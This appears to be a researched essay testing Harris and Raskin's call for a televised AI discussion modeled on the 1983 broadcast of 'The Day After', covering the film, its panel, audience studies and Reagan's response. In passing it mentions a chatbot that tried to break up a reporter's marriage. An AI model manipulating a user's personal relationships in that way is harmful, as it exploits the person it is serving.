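# "The Day After" as a Model for a National Conversation on AI

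## What Harris and Raskin asked for, and the broadcast they recalled

*The Day After* is a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched when the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Later that night, former officials, an astronomer and two writers discussed what to do with nuclear weapons on ABC's live program *Viewpoint*. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful design in technology products. In March 2023 they ended a talk on artificial intelligence by recalling the 1983 broadcast and discussion. They wanted an equally important televised discussion of AI.

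Their request depends on a story about 1983. In it, a very large number of people watch the same broadcast on one night and start to think about a danger they had avoided thinking about. The broadcast also affects their leaders, and policy eventually changes. Harris and Raskin told the story in a few minutes, with some mistakes.

### How the talk ended

Harris and Raskin gave the talk, "The AI Dilemma," to a private gathering of technologists in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Both were already well known for *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. According to the Center for Humane Technology's web page about the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the AI industry had brought their concerns to the Center, and the recording has since drawn 3.6 million views. In the podcast version, also titled *The AI Dilemma*,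 Harris and Raskin (2023) pointed listeners to both *The Day After* and the panel discussion.

Most of the talk is about a race between companies. Harris and Raskin argued that social media companies had competed for attention and done damage that nobody intended. Now companies were competing to put large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in front of as many people as possible. Microsoft was building one into the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had pinned one to the top of its users' chat lists. Harris said that "None of them can stop it on their own," because a company that held back would lose ground to one that didn't.

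Harris and Raskin cited the response to nuclear weapons as a precedent. Harris said that someone working on the bomb in 1944 would have expected either the end of the world or a bomb in every country. Instead, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and governments signed treaties that limited testing. He compared the public release of AI to above-ground nuclear tests. He also credited the United Nations and Bretton Woods, the conference that designed the postwar monetary system. Raskin soon mentioned both again, saying that the world had walked into the nuclear age, "but at least we woke up" and created them.

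The dates rule out the atomic bomb as the reason for creating the Bretton Woods institutions or the UN. The Bretton Woods conference met in July 1944. Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, and hardly any of them knew about the bomb. The delegates at both conferences were responding to the Depression and two world wars. Governments later used the UN to argue about the bomb, so the institutions were of some use in the nuclear age, but they are poor examples of people recognizing the importance of a new technology.

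Harris then asked who had heard of *The Day After*, and about half the room had. He presented the film as a way to make people look at something abstract that they would rather not think about. After 100 million Americans had seen it, he said, it went out to Soviet viewers as well, and "it helped lead to a shared understanding" of where a full-scale nuclear war would end. He played a clip from the panel. The point of the whole exercise, as he told it, was to keep five people in the American defense department and five in the Russian one from deciding whether humanity lives or dies. Nor, he said, should "five people at five companies" put everyone else aboard the AI plane before society has worked out what future it wants. (The plane comes from earlier in the talk, where he likened AI to an aircraft that half of its engineers thought had at least a 10% chance of crashing.)

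Raskin turned this into a proposal, asking the audience to imagine a nationally televised "not debate, but discussion" among the heads of the major labs and companies, civic figures, and leading safety experts "like the Eliezers." He was referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Raskin said the alternative was another newspaper article about a chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

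Harris wanted the discussion to lead to "some kind of negotiated agreement," on the model of nuclear de-escalation. He wanted it to selectively slow the public deployment of large language models, which safety experts had told him and Raskin, over dozens of phone calls, would help most. Companies could continue to research and build systems, but would have to show that they were safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, instead of leaving citizens to prove them dangerous. To the objection that the United States would then lose to China, the two men replied that Chinese developers follow American ones closely and gain most from models that American companies release openly or let leak, so slower releases would slow China too. Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don't need a pause on research*, responded to the recording by making the same distinction between research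 and products, but went further and called for an immediate product recall.

Harris and Raskin did not explain how a television program would bring competing companies to sign an agreement, so that part of their argument depends on the example of 1983.

### The film

By 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had been rivals in the Cold War for almost four decades without fighting each other directly. American policy relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by keeping the ability to retaliate. Under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, neither side had a reason to strike first because the other could still destroy it in return.

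The year 1983 was tense even by Cold War standards. The media scholar Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, describes how President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March, how Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, and how the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear first strike in early November. American plans to station new Pershing II missiles in West Germany had deadlocked arms talks. Reagan's officials were telling the public that people could survive a nuclear war, and one recommended digging a hole and covering it with doors and dirt. Opponents of the arms race campaigned for a nuclear freeze, under which both countries would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans told pollsters that they supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviets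 would honor one.

The film began with Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, not with the freeze. He had the idea during Jimmy Carter's presidency, after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. He hired Edward Hume to write the script and Nicholas Meyer to direct. Stoddard said he wanted to show what would happen to "ordinary Americans," away from the war rooms, and Overpeck describes an entirely domestic target audience. Overpeck's account does not support Harris's claim that the makers set out to reach the citizens of both superpowers.

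Accounts differ on whether the film was political. ABC called it apolitical. The makers gave up the Defense Department's help when officials insisted that the script blame the Soviets for the war, and dropped a reference to the Pershing missiles that supporters of deterrence found inflammatory. But Hume's sources included disarmament books and studies of nuclear destruction, and nothing defending the official line on survival. One source was a 1979 congressional report on the effects of nuclear war. Webb (2019), in *'The Day After'*, traces an appendix to that report, a fictional account of life in Charlottesville after an attack, to a newspaper feature that the Arms Control Association had helped prepare. Before the broadcast, Meyer dropped the neutral tone and told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar."

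In the film, news of a crisis over Berlin comes in fragments, through radio and television, to a surgeon in Kansas City, a farming family preparing a wedding and an airman at a missile silo as they go about their daily lives. Then American missiles launch from the fields and Soviet missiles arrive. It is never clear who started the exchange. Kansas City burns, and the rest of the film follows survivors through radiation sickness, overcrowded hospital wards and the failure of government. Officials advise farmers to scrape off the poisoned topsoil and plant again. Squatters kill the farmer on his land. In the last scene, the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger holds him. A closing text warns that a real nuclear war would be worse.

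People fought over the film for weeks before it aired. Freeze groups got hold of advance copies, planned viewing parties and printed discussion guides, and one activist boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for the cause. Conservatives also expected the film to be powerful, and this alarmed them. The preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal time for supporters of deterrence, and the publisher of the magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria." ABC 17 News quotes Stoddard's recollection that advertisers were "terrified to be in the movie," which carried no commercials in its last 45 minutes. Overpeck writes that the dispute helped bring in tens of millions more viewers than anyone had expected.

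Most accounts say about 100 million people watched the film, but Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, give the figure as "over 80 million." The household measurements are firmer. The film had a rating of 46 and a share of 62, meaning that 46% of all American homes with a television, and 62% of those with a set in use, had it on. That is about 38.5 million homes, so the gap between 80 and 100 million may mostly reflect whether one assumes two viewers per set or two and a half.

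On either count it was the most-watched television film up to that time, and Harris described it correctly in 2023. But he overstated its audience in March 2026, when he called the film "the most watched television event in human history" in *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast about a new AI documentary. *The Day After* wasn't even the most-watched program of 1983, since the final episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* had drawn nearly 106 million viewers that February. TV Guide ranks it second among all films shown on television, behind a 1976 showing of *Gone with the Wind*.

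### The panel

ABC added the discussion because the film was controversial. In *An interview with Ted Koppel on the meaning of The Day After* (Mecklin, 2018), Koppel, the moderator, recalled that the network asked its news division for something to follow the film because so many people thought it defeatist. The program ran for 80 minutes without commercials, from 9:25 to 10:45 p.m. in Chicago, according to The Museum of Classic Chicago Television, which holds a recording. Koppel did not remember the ratings but guessed that 10 or 15 million people watched. If he is right, most of the people who saw the film never saw the discussion that Harris and Raskin admired.

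Koppel began by telling viewers to look out of the window: "It's all still there." In the transcript, *Discussion panel held immediately after the broadcast of The Day After* (2016), he then says the guests are there to discuss, "and I do mean discuss, not debate," almost exactly the phrase Raskin used forty years later. Before the discussion, he interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who spoke from his home. Koppel asked whether the film showed the future as it will be or only as it may be. "Neither," Shultz answered. He said that nuclear war was unacceptable, that American policy had prevented it for decades, and that the United States kept its weapons only so that nobody would use them. He added that the president wanted to reduce their number, eventually to zero. When Koppel asked what ordinary citizens could do besides support the president's policies, Shultz suggested little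 beyond wide support for the proposals already made in Geneva.

Then Shultz left, and six men took over:

| Panelist | Position in November 1983 |
|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | Astronomer, co-author of a new study of the effects of nuclear war |
| Henry Kissinger | Former Secretary of State |
| Robert McNamara | Former Secretary of Defense |
| Brent Scowcroft | Retired general, former national security adviser, chairman of Reagan's commission on the MX missile |
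| William F. Buckley Jr. | Conservative columnist, founder of *National Review* |
| Elie Wiesel | Writer and Holocaust survivor |

Harris told his audience that the panel included "the head of the Department of Defense," but McNamara had left that post fifteen years earlier, and he spent much of the evening criticizing nuclear policy under several administrations. The slip matters because Raskin wanted the heads of the AI companies, who make the decisions, to sit in the same discussion as their critics. In 1983 Shultz, the one serving member of the cabinet, spoke first and alone, and no panelist could question him. Later in the program Sagan disputed Shultz's claim about reductions, saying that the thousand warheads leaving Europe were largely obsolete short-range weapons and that the stock of long-range American warheads was due to grow from 9,000 to 14,000. Shultz was no longer there to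 answer, and Koppel asked to leave the matter "in those general terms" because statistics made his mind reel.

The panelists agreed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but disagreed about where the danger came from. Sagan thought it came from the number of weapons. He reported that the film was too mild, because smoke and dust from burning cities could darken the sky and bring freezing temperatures for months, a "nuclear winter" that might end the human species. He thought about a thousand long-range warheads could be enough to cause this, and the world had 18,000. He therefore wanted to get well below a thousand, which he thought would still be plenty to deter an attack. He compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000, each worrying about who was ahead.

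Kissinger called the film "simple-minded" because it showed what nobody denied. "Are we supposed to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" he asked. He thought that wars grow out of political crises and that smaller arsenals might make matters worse, since a country with few weapons tends to aim them at cities, where they kill the most people. Scowcroft added that small arsenals would tempt other countries to catch up. He thought the real risk was miscalculation in a crisis, when each side is guessing at the other's strength and will, and that the remedy was a force clearly strong enough that Soviet leaders could never imagine gaining from an attack. He defended the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, arguing that the Soviets were ahead in land-based missiles and would not negotiate away that lead unless they had something to gain.

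McNamara stood somewhere between them. He accepted that the numbers were absurd, with about 40,000 warheads between the two sides, but doubted that anyone could cut them by more than half in 10 or 15 years. He thought the urgent task was therefore to make their use less likely, and said he had more than a dozen measures in mind. One was a public promise never to launch on warning, which means firing missiles on a report of an incoming attack before anything has landed. Such reports had been false before. Kissinger agreed that no government should launch on warning but saw some value in leaving an enemy unsure. This was probably the most useful exchange of the night, because the two former officials established what they agreed on and narrowed their disagreement to whether a government should make the promise publicly.

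Buckley said the film was part of an effort to "debilitate the United States" and that the true catastrophe was life under Soviet rule. When Sagan described human extinction, Buckley called it good news, because a Soviet government that knew of this danger would never strike first. Sagan was surprised to find that he agreed. Wiesel said he was scared. He worried less about the superpowers than about a smaller state whose leader would not hesitate.

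Well-informed questions from the studio audience filled much of the remaining time. People asked about defenses in space, how to verify arms reductions, and why the country was building a ten-warhead missile if single-warhead missiles were safer. A teacher asked how to give despairing students some hope. Another audience member pointed out that three quarters of the public supported the nuclear freeze, yet nobody had mentioned it all evening. Sagan called it an excellent first step, but McNamara and Kissinger both thought it missed the main problem. No leader of the freeze campaign sat on the panel, which weakens Harris's description of the program as "a democratic dialogue about what future we want."

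Koppel, watching the program again in 2018, told Mecklin that nobody had interrupted anybody. That overstates it a little, since McNamara had to ask "May I finish?" and Koppel himself cut people off all evening. But guests got minutes at a time to develop an argument, and they often answered one another. In his closing remarks, Koppel said that the possible annihilation of the human race needed above all to be considered calmly. In that respect, he said, *The Day After* "may have been less than useful," though it would have done some good if it had made the country less complacent.

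## What the broadcast changed in public opinion

Koppel hoped the film had made Americans less complacent, and researchers who questioned people before and after the broadcast found something close to that. Many people thought more about nuclear war and felt worse about it. Support for particular arms policies barely changed, although both sides in the fight over the film had expected a larger effect.

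### What each side expected

Freeze campaigners wanted recruits, especially people who had never paid attention to nuclear weapons. Overpeck found in their files that they worked hard to look ordinary. They told organizers to fill the viewing parties with families and neighbors, and to focus on churches, schools and colleges. An official of Ground Zero, one of the groups, proposed using the American flag so that peace work would stop looking unpatriotic. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, appeared on more than 150 television programs and 100 radio programs around the time of the broadcast. Another group had licensed the phone number 800-NUCLEAR and planned to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to run the ad that night or for 48 hours afterwards.

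The White House also expected the film to affect viewers. Its communications director, David Gergen, said it would leave many people with "a sense of hopelessness" and complained that it did not address how to prevent a nuclear war.

People who agreed with the film's supposed message worried about its effects too. The National Education Association, a teachers' union that backed a nuclear freeze, issued its first "parent advisory" about a television program (Education Week, 1983). It warned parents not to let children watch alone. Some antinuclear doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to treat distraught viewers.

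### Policy views hardly moved

William Adams and colleagues telephoned 510 people across the country on the evening of the broadcast, before the film began, and another 418 after it ended. Only hours separated the two sets of interviews, so other news is unlikely to have affected the comparison. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, nor did opposition to unilateral disarmament, in which the United States would give up its weapons whatever the Soviets did. People interviewed after the film considered nuclear war no more likely or severe than those interviewed before it. Controlling for age, education, sex and party did not change these results.

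Answers did change on whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, the leading Democratic contender for 1984, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Before the film, nearly 47% refused to single out either man, and afterwards 58% refused. Adams and colleagues called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, after the tendency of citizens to support a president in a crisis. The name seems a little strong, since declining to blame Reagan is less than supporting him. But Overpeck mentions a poll in *Time* in which more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after watching. Shultz may have contributed to the change, since some of the people who answered the telephone late that evening had probably just heard him say that the president wanted fewer weapons.

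The survey sampled only about 500 people before the broadcast and 400 after, so a change of less than about five points in support for a freeze would be hard to tell from chance. Five percent of American adults was more than eight million people. The survey therefore rules out a mass change of opinion, but not a shift large enough to help a campaign. The second group also answered within hours of the broadcast, before they had talked the film over with anyone.

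The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), a conservative research institute, later approvingly quoted the conclusion that a single program "won't spin people around," however high its ratings. On that view, activists need new facts to change minds, and others must verify those facts and repeat them many times.

### Attention and fear did

Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985), in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, instead interviewed the same people before and after the film, which let them track changes in individuals. They found larger effects on salience (how much the issue was on people's minds) and knowledge than on attitudes. They also attributed more of the effect to the coverage around the film than to the film itself.

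*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports the largest changes, from a household survey conducted two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient. People rated their chances of surviving one lower than before, and fewer wanted to survive. Their feelings about nuclear war had become more passive, and they were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak described these reactions as depressive. Yet the same people were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

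Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, draws on an earlier study that may help explain why people would plan to do more while believing that it would achieve less. Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman analyzed surveys of high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and separated "nuclear concern" from "nuclear despair." Students high in concern often worried about nuclear war, and tended to be interested in government and inclined to take part in politics. Students high in despair expected annihilation and tended to withdraw. The two were uncorrelated, so a student could easily have both, and one film could plausibly have raised both.

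A less flattering explanation is that intentions are easy to state. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people did nothing about nuclear war beyond telling pollsters that they favored a freeze. They didn't write to Congress, join or fund a group, or even sign petitions, and nothing suggested that they expected such actions to have an effect. If the film lowered that expectation further, many of the new intentions were probably never acted on.

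The best explanation for why fear did not change people's views on policy comes from a small study of students. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 undergraduates a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it, without telling them the purpose. Only those who had watched the film became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harm, but their attitudes to arms control did not change. Those attitudes also depended on whether a student thought the Soviets wanted arms control, how likely war seemed, and how much nuclear superiority mattered, and the film did little or nothing to change these other beliefs. A viewer could be horrified and still think that the Soviets would cheat on a treaty, which was much the same objection Kissinger had made on the panel.

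Overpeck recounts how two families responded to the film on public television's *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* the day after the broadcast. The Levys, who supported deterrence, thought the film was propaganda to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, but neither could name a particular part they agreed or disagreed with.

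### Was it the film or the argument about it?

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Adams and colleagues mostly asked what people thought about weapons and war, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked more about how people felt and what they meant to do. Even two measures of salience can produce different results. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, telephoned 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. They concluded that watching made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as a main concern, but did not change how important they rated nuclear war when the interviewer asked about it alongside inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad.

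The timing of the first interviews also matters. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had been reading and hearing about the film for weeks. Any effect of that coverage was already present in the first interviews by Adams and colleagues, so their comparison could not detect it. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier and could catch more of it. They found many of the changes across their whole sample, including people who never watched, and attributed them partly to the public controversy. This agrees with Feldman and Sigelman. However, Nelson and Slem also started before the broadcast and still found no change on arms control, where freeze campaigners had hoped for one.

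Besides the controversy, two events in those weeks could have put nuclear war on the minds of people who did not watch the broadcast. On 30 October, Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with 80 million readers by Powell's account. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva. As the political scientist Larry Bartels writes in *Messages received*, researchers who follow public opinion as a whole over time usually cannot separate the effect of the media from the effect of the events that the media report.

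Comparing viewers with non-viewers partly addresses this problem, since both groups lived through the same news. But people chose whether to watch. The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* reports no effect of seeing the film, and also that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to see it. In Knoxville, viewers and non-viewers differed in how much they discussed nuclear issues, and Miller and Quarles attributed this to who had chosen to watch. A researcher who ignored such differences could easily mistake them for effects of the film.

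Non-viewers can also change in ways that are hard to interpret. In *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), Steyaert and several colleagues expected the film to make viewers less willing to act, because it frightened them without offering a way out. They tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to 316 students who hadn't seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. Steyaert and colleagues suggested that the publicity had made non-viewers think about the subject too, but less grimly than viewers did. They acknowledged that most other studies of the film hadn't found this effect, and I wouldn't rely much on the result because so few students were tested twice.

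A randomized experiment could have measured how the film affected individual viewers. Researchers could have chosen half of a group by lot to watch it and asked the other half to do something else that evening. But the experiment would have missed the effect of half the country watching the same film and arguing about it for weeks, because the people kept from watching would have heard the argument anyway. Harris and Raskin's proposal depends on this larger effect. The best evidence for it is the change among non-viewers, which other events might also explain.

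### Opinion before the broadcast

The freeze was already so popular that support had little room to grow. It had won ballot measures in eight states in November 1982. Fiske puts support at 77% and found few differences by sex, age, income or education. David Craig, who wrote a book crediting the film with helping to end the Cold War, told the Boston broadcaster GBH that the film caused only "a nominal shift in public opinion" because the public already supported disarmament.

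Public support for the freeze may not have been very strong. In a poll that TIME published after the 1982 elections, 39% agreed with Reagan's unsupported claim that foreign Communists had duped the leaders of the freeze movement. The film might therefore have made existing supporters more committed without adding new ones, and a question about whether people favor a freeze would not measure that change.

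Powell finds that expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already declining when ABC broadcast *The Day After*. He argues that nuclear fears competed with more immediate worries such as unemployment and the economy. Measured levels of fear varied with the question asked. In one poll in late 1981, three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. But in local surveys that Fiske cites, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at a third, and people in Chicago put it at a half.

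Most people already believed that a nuclear war would kill them. About 70% rated their chances of survival as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend of hers with cancer, who has a one-in-three chance of dying but rarely dwells on it. People asked by researchers to picture a nuclear war mostly described general ruin and wrecked buildings, and said less about injured people. The film showed injured people, which probably explains why it could upset viewers while telling them little they would have disputed.

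### Calls, hotlines and vigils

The broadcast did not cause the panic that some had expected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'*, ABC received 1,075 calls just after the film, or about one for every 100,000 viewers. Of those calls, 662 were supportive, 393 were negative and 20 were requests for information. Hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. "We anticipated a panic," said one Washington-area operator, who had instead heard from thoughtful people.

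Children coped better than many adults had feared. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), researchers telephoned a random sample of parents the night after the broadcast and found that the film had not upset children very much overall. As the researchers had predicted, older children were more upset than younger ones, presumably because they understood it better. Some children did take it hard, including a ten-year-old, apparently watching alone, who called a Washington station in distress.

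The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. The forms they used are in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983). Operators were to tell each caller that nothing was "more important to the President than his work to prevent nuclear war," and then ask whether Reagan was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of weapons. They could record a caller who opposed nuclear war as either for or against the president, and there was a separate line for fear. Some operators added a category by hand for people who thought the film was badly made or propaganda. Because callers first heard a statement in Reagan's favor, the tallies are no guide to what the public thought, but the forms show which reactions the White House expected.

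More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, the Kansas town where much of the film takes place, and its mayor offered to host a disarmament summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. But Adams and colleagues found no new crusade against nuclear weapons when they looked at messages to the White House, Congress and ABC, and at contacts with counseling services and antinuclear groups. Six months later, one high-school senior told *The New York Times* that the nuclear issue would weigh heavily in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another student called the film a "flop" that his friends had soon tired of discussing.

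Overpeck accepts that the film had little effect on opinion about a freeze, but thinks this is partly beside the point. More than half of American adults watched it, and many went on to argue about it, march or join a group. He thinks that drawing ordinary people into an argument usually left to experts is one of television's most important jobs in a democracy. I find this a persuasive defense of the broadcast, though much of the participation came from a movement that was already large and had spent months preparing for that night. Physicians for Social Responsibility claimed afterwards that more people wanted to get involved, but Overpeck notes that it cited no research.

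Harris and Raskin want a broadcast to lead to an agreement, so participation alone is not enough. The surveys give some support for the first step, since people did pay more attention to the danger, but almost none for the idea that viewers then demanded a different policy. If the film helped change American policy, it must have done so mainly in some other way.

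## What the film changed in Reagan and in arms control

People who credit *The Day After* with changing policy usually say that it changed Reagan. In their account, he watched the film, became depressed, stopped believing that the United States could win a nuclear war, and then signed the INF Treaty, the December 1987 agreement that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Meyer, the film's director, also tells the story this way. In *TWELVE WORDS THAT CHANGED MY LIFE*, he says reporters told him after the broadcast that he had changed nobody's mind about a winnable nuclear war, "But it turns out one mind had been blown," meaning Reagan's.

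Harris and Raskin told much the same story on the Center for Humane Technology podcast in March 2026. Raskin said Reagan described in his memoir how the film led him to see nuclear war as something everyone would lose. Harris added the 1987 treaty to the account, but said the film "wasn't the magic bullet that solved everything" and had only nudged the world in a different direction.

Reagan did find the film depressing. The evidence for the rest of the story is much weaker.

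### What Reagan wrote in his diary

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, says in his Military History Now article *'The Day After'* (2023) that the White House had asked ABC for a copy and that Reagan's chief of staff objected to his watching it.

In his diary entry for that day, Reagan called the film "powerfully done" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed." He noted that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising spots and added, "I can see why." He couldn't tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes," but he himself felt that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war."

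When Raskin quoted this sentence in 2026, he left out the deterrent. In his version, Reagan wrote only that we must do all we can to see that we never have a nuclear war, which makes it sound as if the film changed his mind. In the full sentence, Reagan was shaken by the film and concluded that he needed the policy he already had. Raskin also said that Reagan had screened the film for his national security advisers, but Reagan mentioned no advisers in the entry.

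Reagan saw the film on tape 41 days before ABC broadcast it, so his reaction came before the audience of 100 million, the *Viewpoint* panel and the national argument the next morning. The early publicity may have made him want to see it, but public conversation otherwise played no part in its effect on him, and he could have reacted the same way if ABC had never shown it.

Reagan wrote about the film again on 18 November, two days before the broadcast: "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda but we're going to take it over." Shultz would appear on ABC right after the film to say that it showed why the administration should keep doing what it was doing.

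In the same entry, Reagan described a briefing by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the complete American plan for a nuclear attack. He called it a "most sobering experience." The film did not prompt the briefing; the chiefs had been working on the plan for two years, since Reagan asked for it in October 1981.

Earlier that day he had talked with Shultz about setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack them. This looks more like the beginning of a new policy than anything he wrote about the film. Having recently seen the film may have made him readier to think this way, but he did not connect the two, and a few lines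 later he called the film propaganda.

### How the White House used the broadcast

Reagan's staff had already been planning how to respond. Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, saw the film on 2 November and sent a memo the next day to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Hopkins expected the film to have a significant effect on public opinion, and wanted either to limit the damage or to "take advantage of the film." He suggested that Reagan speak on national television for five minutes immediately before it. He warned that a speech earlier in the week might increase the audience.

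In the address Hopkins drafted, Reagan would have told viewers that he wanted to reduce both countries' arsenals and eventually dismantle them. He would have blamed the Soviets for blocking an agreement. He would also have said that a freeze would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities and give the Soviets no reason to negotiate, while missile defenses might one day make an attack like the one in the film impossible.

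Hopkins also drafted a newspaper article advising supporters of a strong defense not to criticize ABC, complain about political bias or argue over exactly how bad a nuclear war would be. He accepted that a full-scale one would end civilization. He thought the film had settled whether anyone could win, so the debate could move on to how to prevent a war. Because the film was ambiguous about who started the war, he could then easily propose a different plot, in which the United States freezes its weapons unilaterally, the Soviets feel emboldened to close off West Berlin, and the same war follows.

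In the end, Shultz spoke for the administration after the film. Two days later, Reagan called the film "well-handled" but told reporters that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know." Nuclear war would be horrible, he said, "which is why we're doing what we're doing." He had written almost the same words in his diary before the broadcast. Gizmodo even describes Reagan as believing that the film validated everything about his tough nuclear policy. That account is hard to reconcile with how depressed he was in October, but it fits his public statements better than the story that the film converted him.

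The administration also went ahead with deploying Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe at the end of 1983. Reagan believed the missiles would push the Soviets back to negotiations. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

### The memoir and the telegram

Overpeck cites three pages on the film and its aftermath in Reagan's 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, where Reagan repeated his diary's remarks about feeling depressed and needing a deterrent. Reagan also compared the film with the November briefing, writing in a passage Craig quotes that the sequence of events in the war plan "parallels those in the ABC movie." The best evidence that the film affected him is that he still remembered it seven years later and associated it with one of the most disturbing meetings of his presidency.

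According to Overpeck, Reagan also wrote that the film showed him a nuclear war could not be won, and that he was alarmed to find people in both the American and Soviet militaries who thought otherwise. Raskin's description of the memoir therefore has some basis. But the policy Reagan went on to discuss was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his missile defense program, which he ordered officials to speed up. Neither Overpeck nor Craig cites a passage in which Reagan credits the film with the INF Treaty, though Craig would have had good reason to quote one.

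SDI later became an obstacle to that treaty. Soviet negotiators tied an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to limits on SDI, and the talks stalled until the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, separated the two issues in February 1987. If the film made Reagan more determined to build missile defenses, it may have delayed the treaty.

Reagan had also said that nuclear war was unwinnable before he saw the film. The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Boston Review, quotes a radio address of 17 April 1982 in which Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." At a press conference two weeks earlier, he had said that in such a war "everybody would be a loser." Raskin thinks Reagan learned almost exactly this view from the film 18 months later.

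Those statements might have been meant mainly to calm the public, and Wittner presents them as part of the administration's response to antinuclear protest. But Reagan's interest in reducing nuclear weapons was older than the protests. According to a Washington Times (2009) review of a book by two of his former advisers, he opposed the SALT II arms treaty before he became president because it only slowed the growth of arsenals, and he thought the two sides should have been negotiating reductions. Even Craig calls Reagan a "nuclear abolitionist" whose staff kept his views well hidden. Reagan held this conviction before he saw the film, though the film could have made it more vivid.

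Other evidence of the film's effect on Reagan comes from Meyer, often secondhand. He told Hannah McBride, in *The TV movie that terrified America*, that Reagan's official biographer, Edmund Morris, had seen the president upset only once, when he "went into a funk" after a screening of *The Day After*. Morris cannot have seen this himself, because he did not become the official biographer until 1985. He may have told Meyer about Reagan's diary, which does support the claim that the film affected Reagan, but in that case Meyer's story is not a second source.

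The most quoted evidence is a telegram. Meyer told the *Lawrence Journal-World* in 2003 (*Fallout from 'The Day After'*) that Reagan's "administration" sent it to him when Reagan signed the missile agreement at Reykjavik in 1986. It read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." Webb repeated the message in a 2019 piece for the Arms Control Association, but named Reagan as the sender and 1987 as the year.

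The Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington more than a year later. Meyer makes the same mistake in his own essay, where he has Reagan flying to Iceland to sign it, but he doesn't mention a telegram there, although it would have been the perfect ending. Neither the 2003 article nor Webb's reproduces the telegram or gives the location of a copy. The story shouldn't be treated as evidence unless a copy turns up, and even then a gracious note to a filmmaker would be poor evidence of why two governments signed a treaty.

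### Did Reagan reverse course?

The strongest scholarly case for the film's influence is in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), by the political scientist Beth Fischer. She dated the change in Reagan's Soviet policy to January 1984, when he began to speak about the Soviet Union in a much more conciliatory way. Gorbachev did not take office until March 1985, so he could not have caused the change. Fischer looked for the cause in the alarming events of late 1983, including the film, the war-plan briefing and Soviet fears about Able Archer, a NATO exercise that November.

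Craig makes a similar argument. He lists the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner, the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, the invasion of Grenada and the war scare, and says that these events, "including the impact of watching *The Day After*," led to a stark reversal. But they all happened within about three months, so the timing of a change in January 1984 can't show how much the film contributed.

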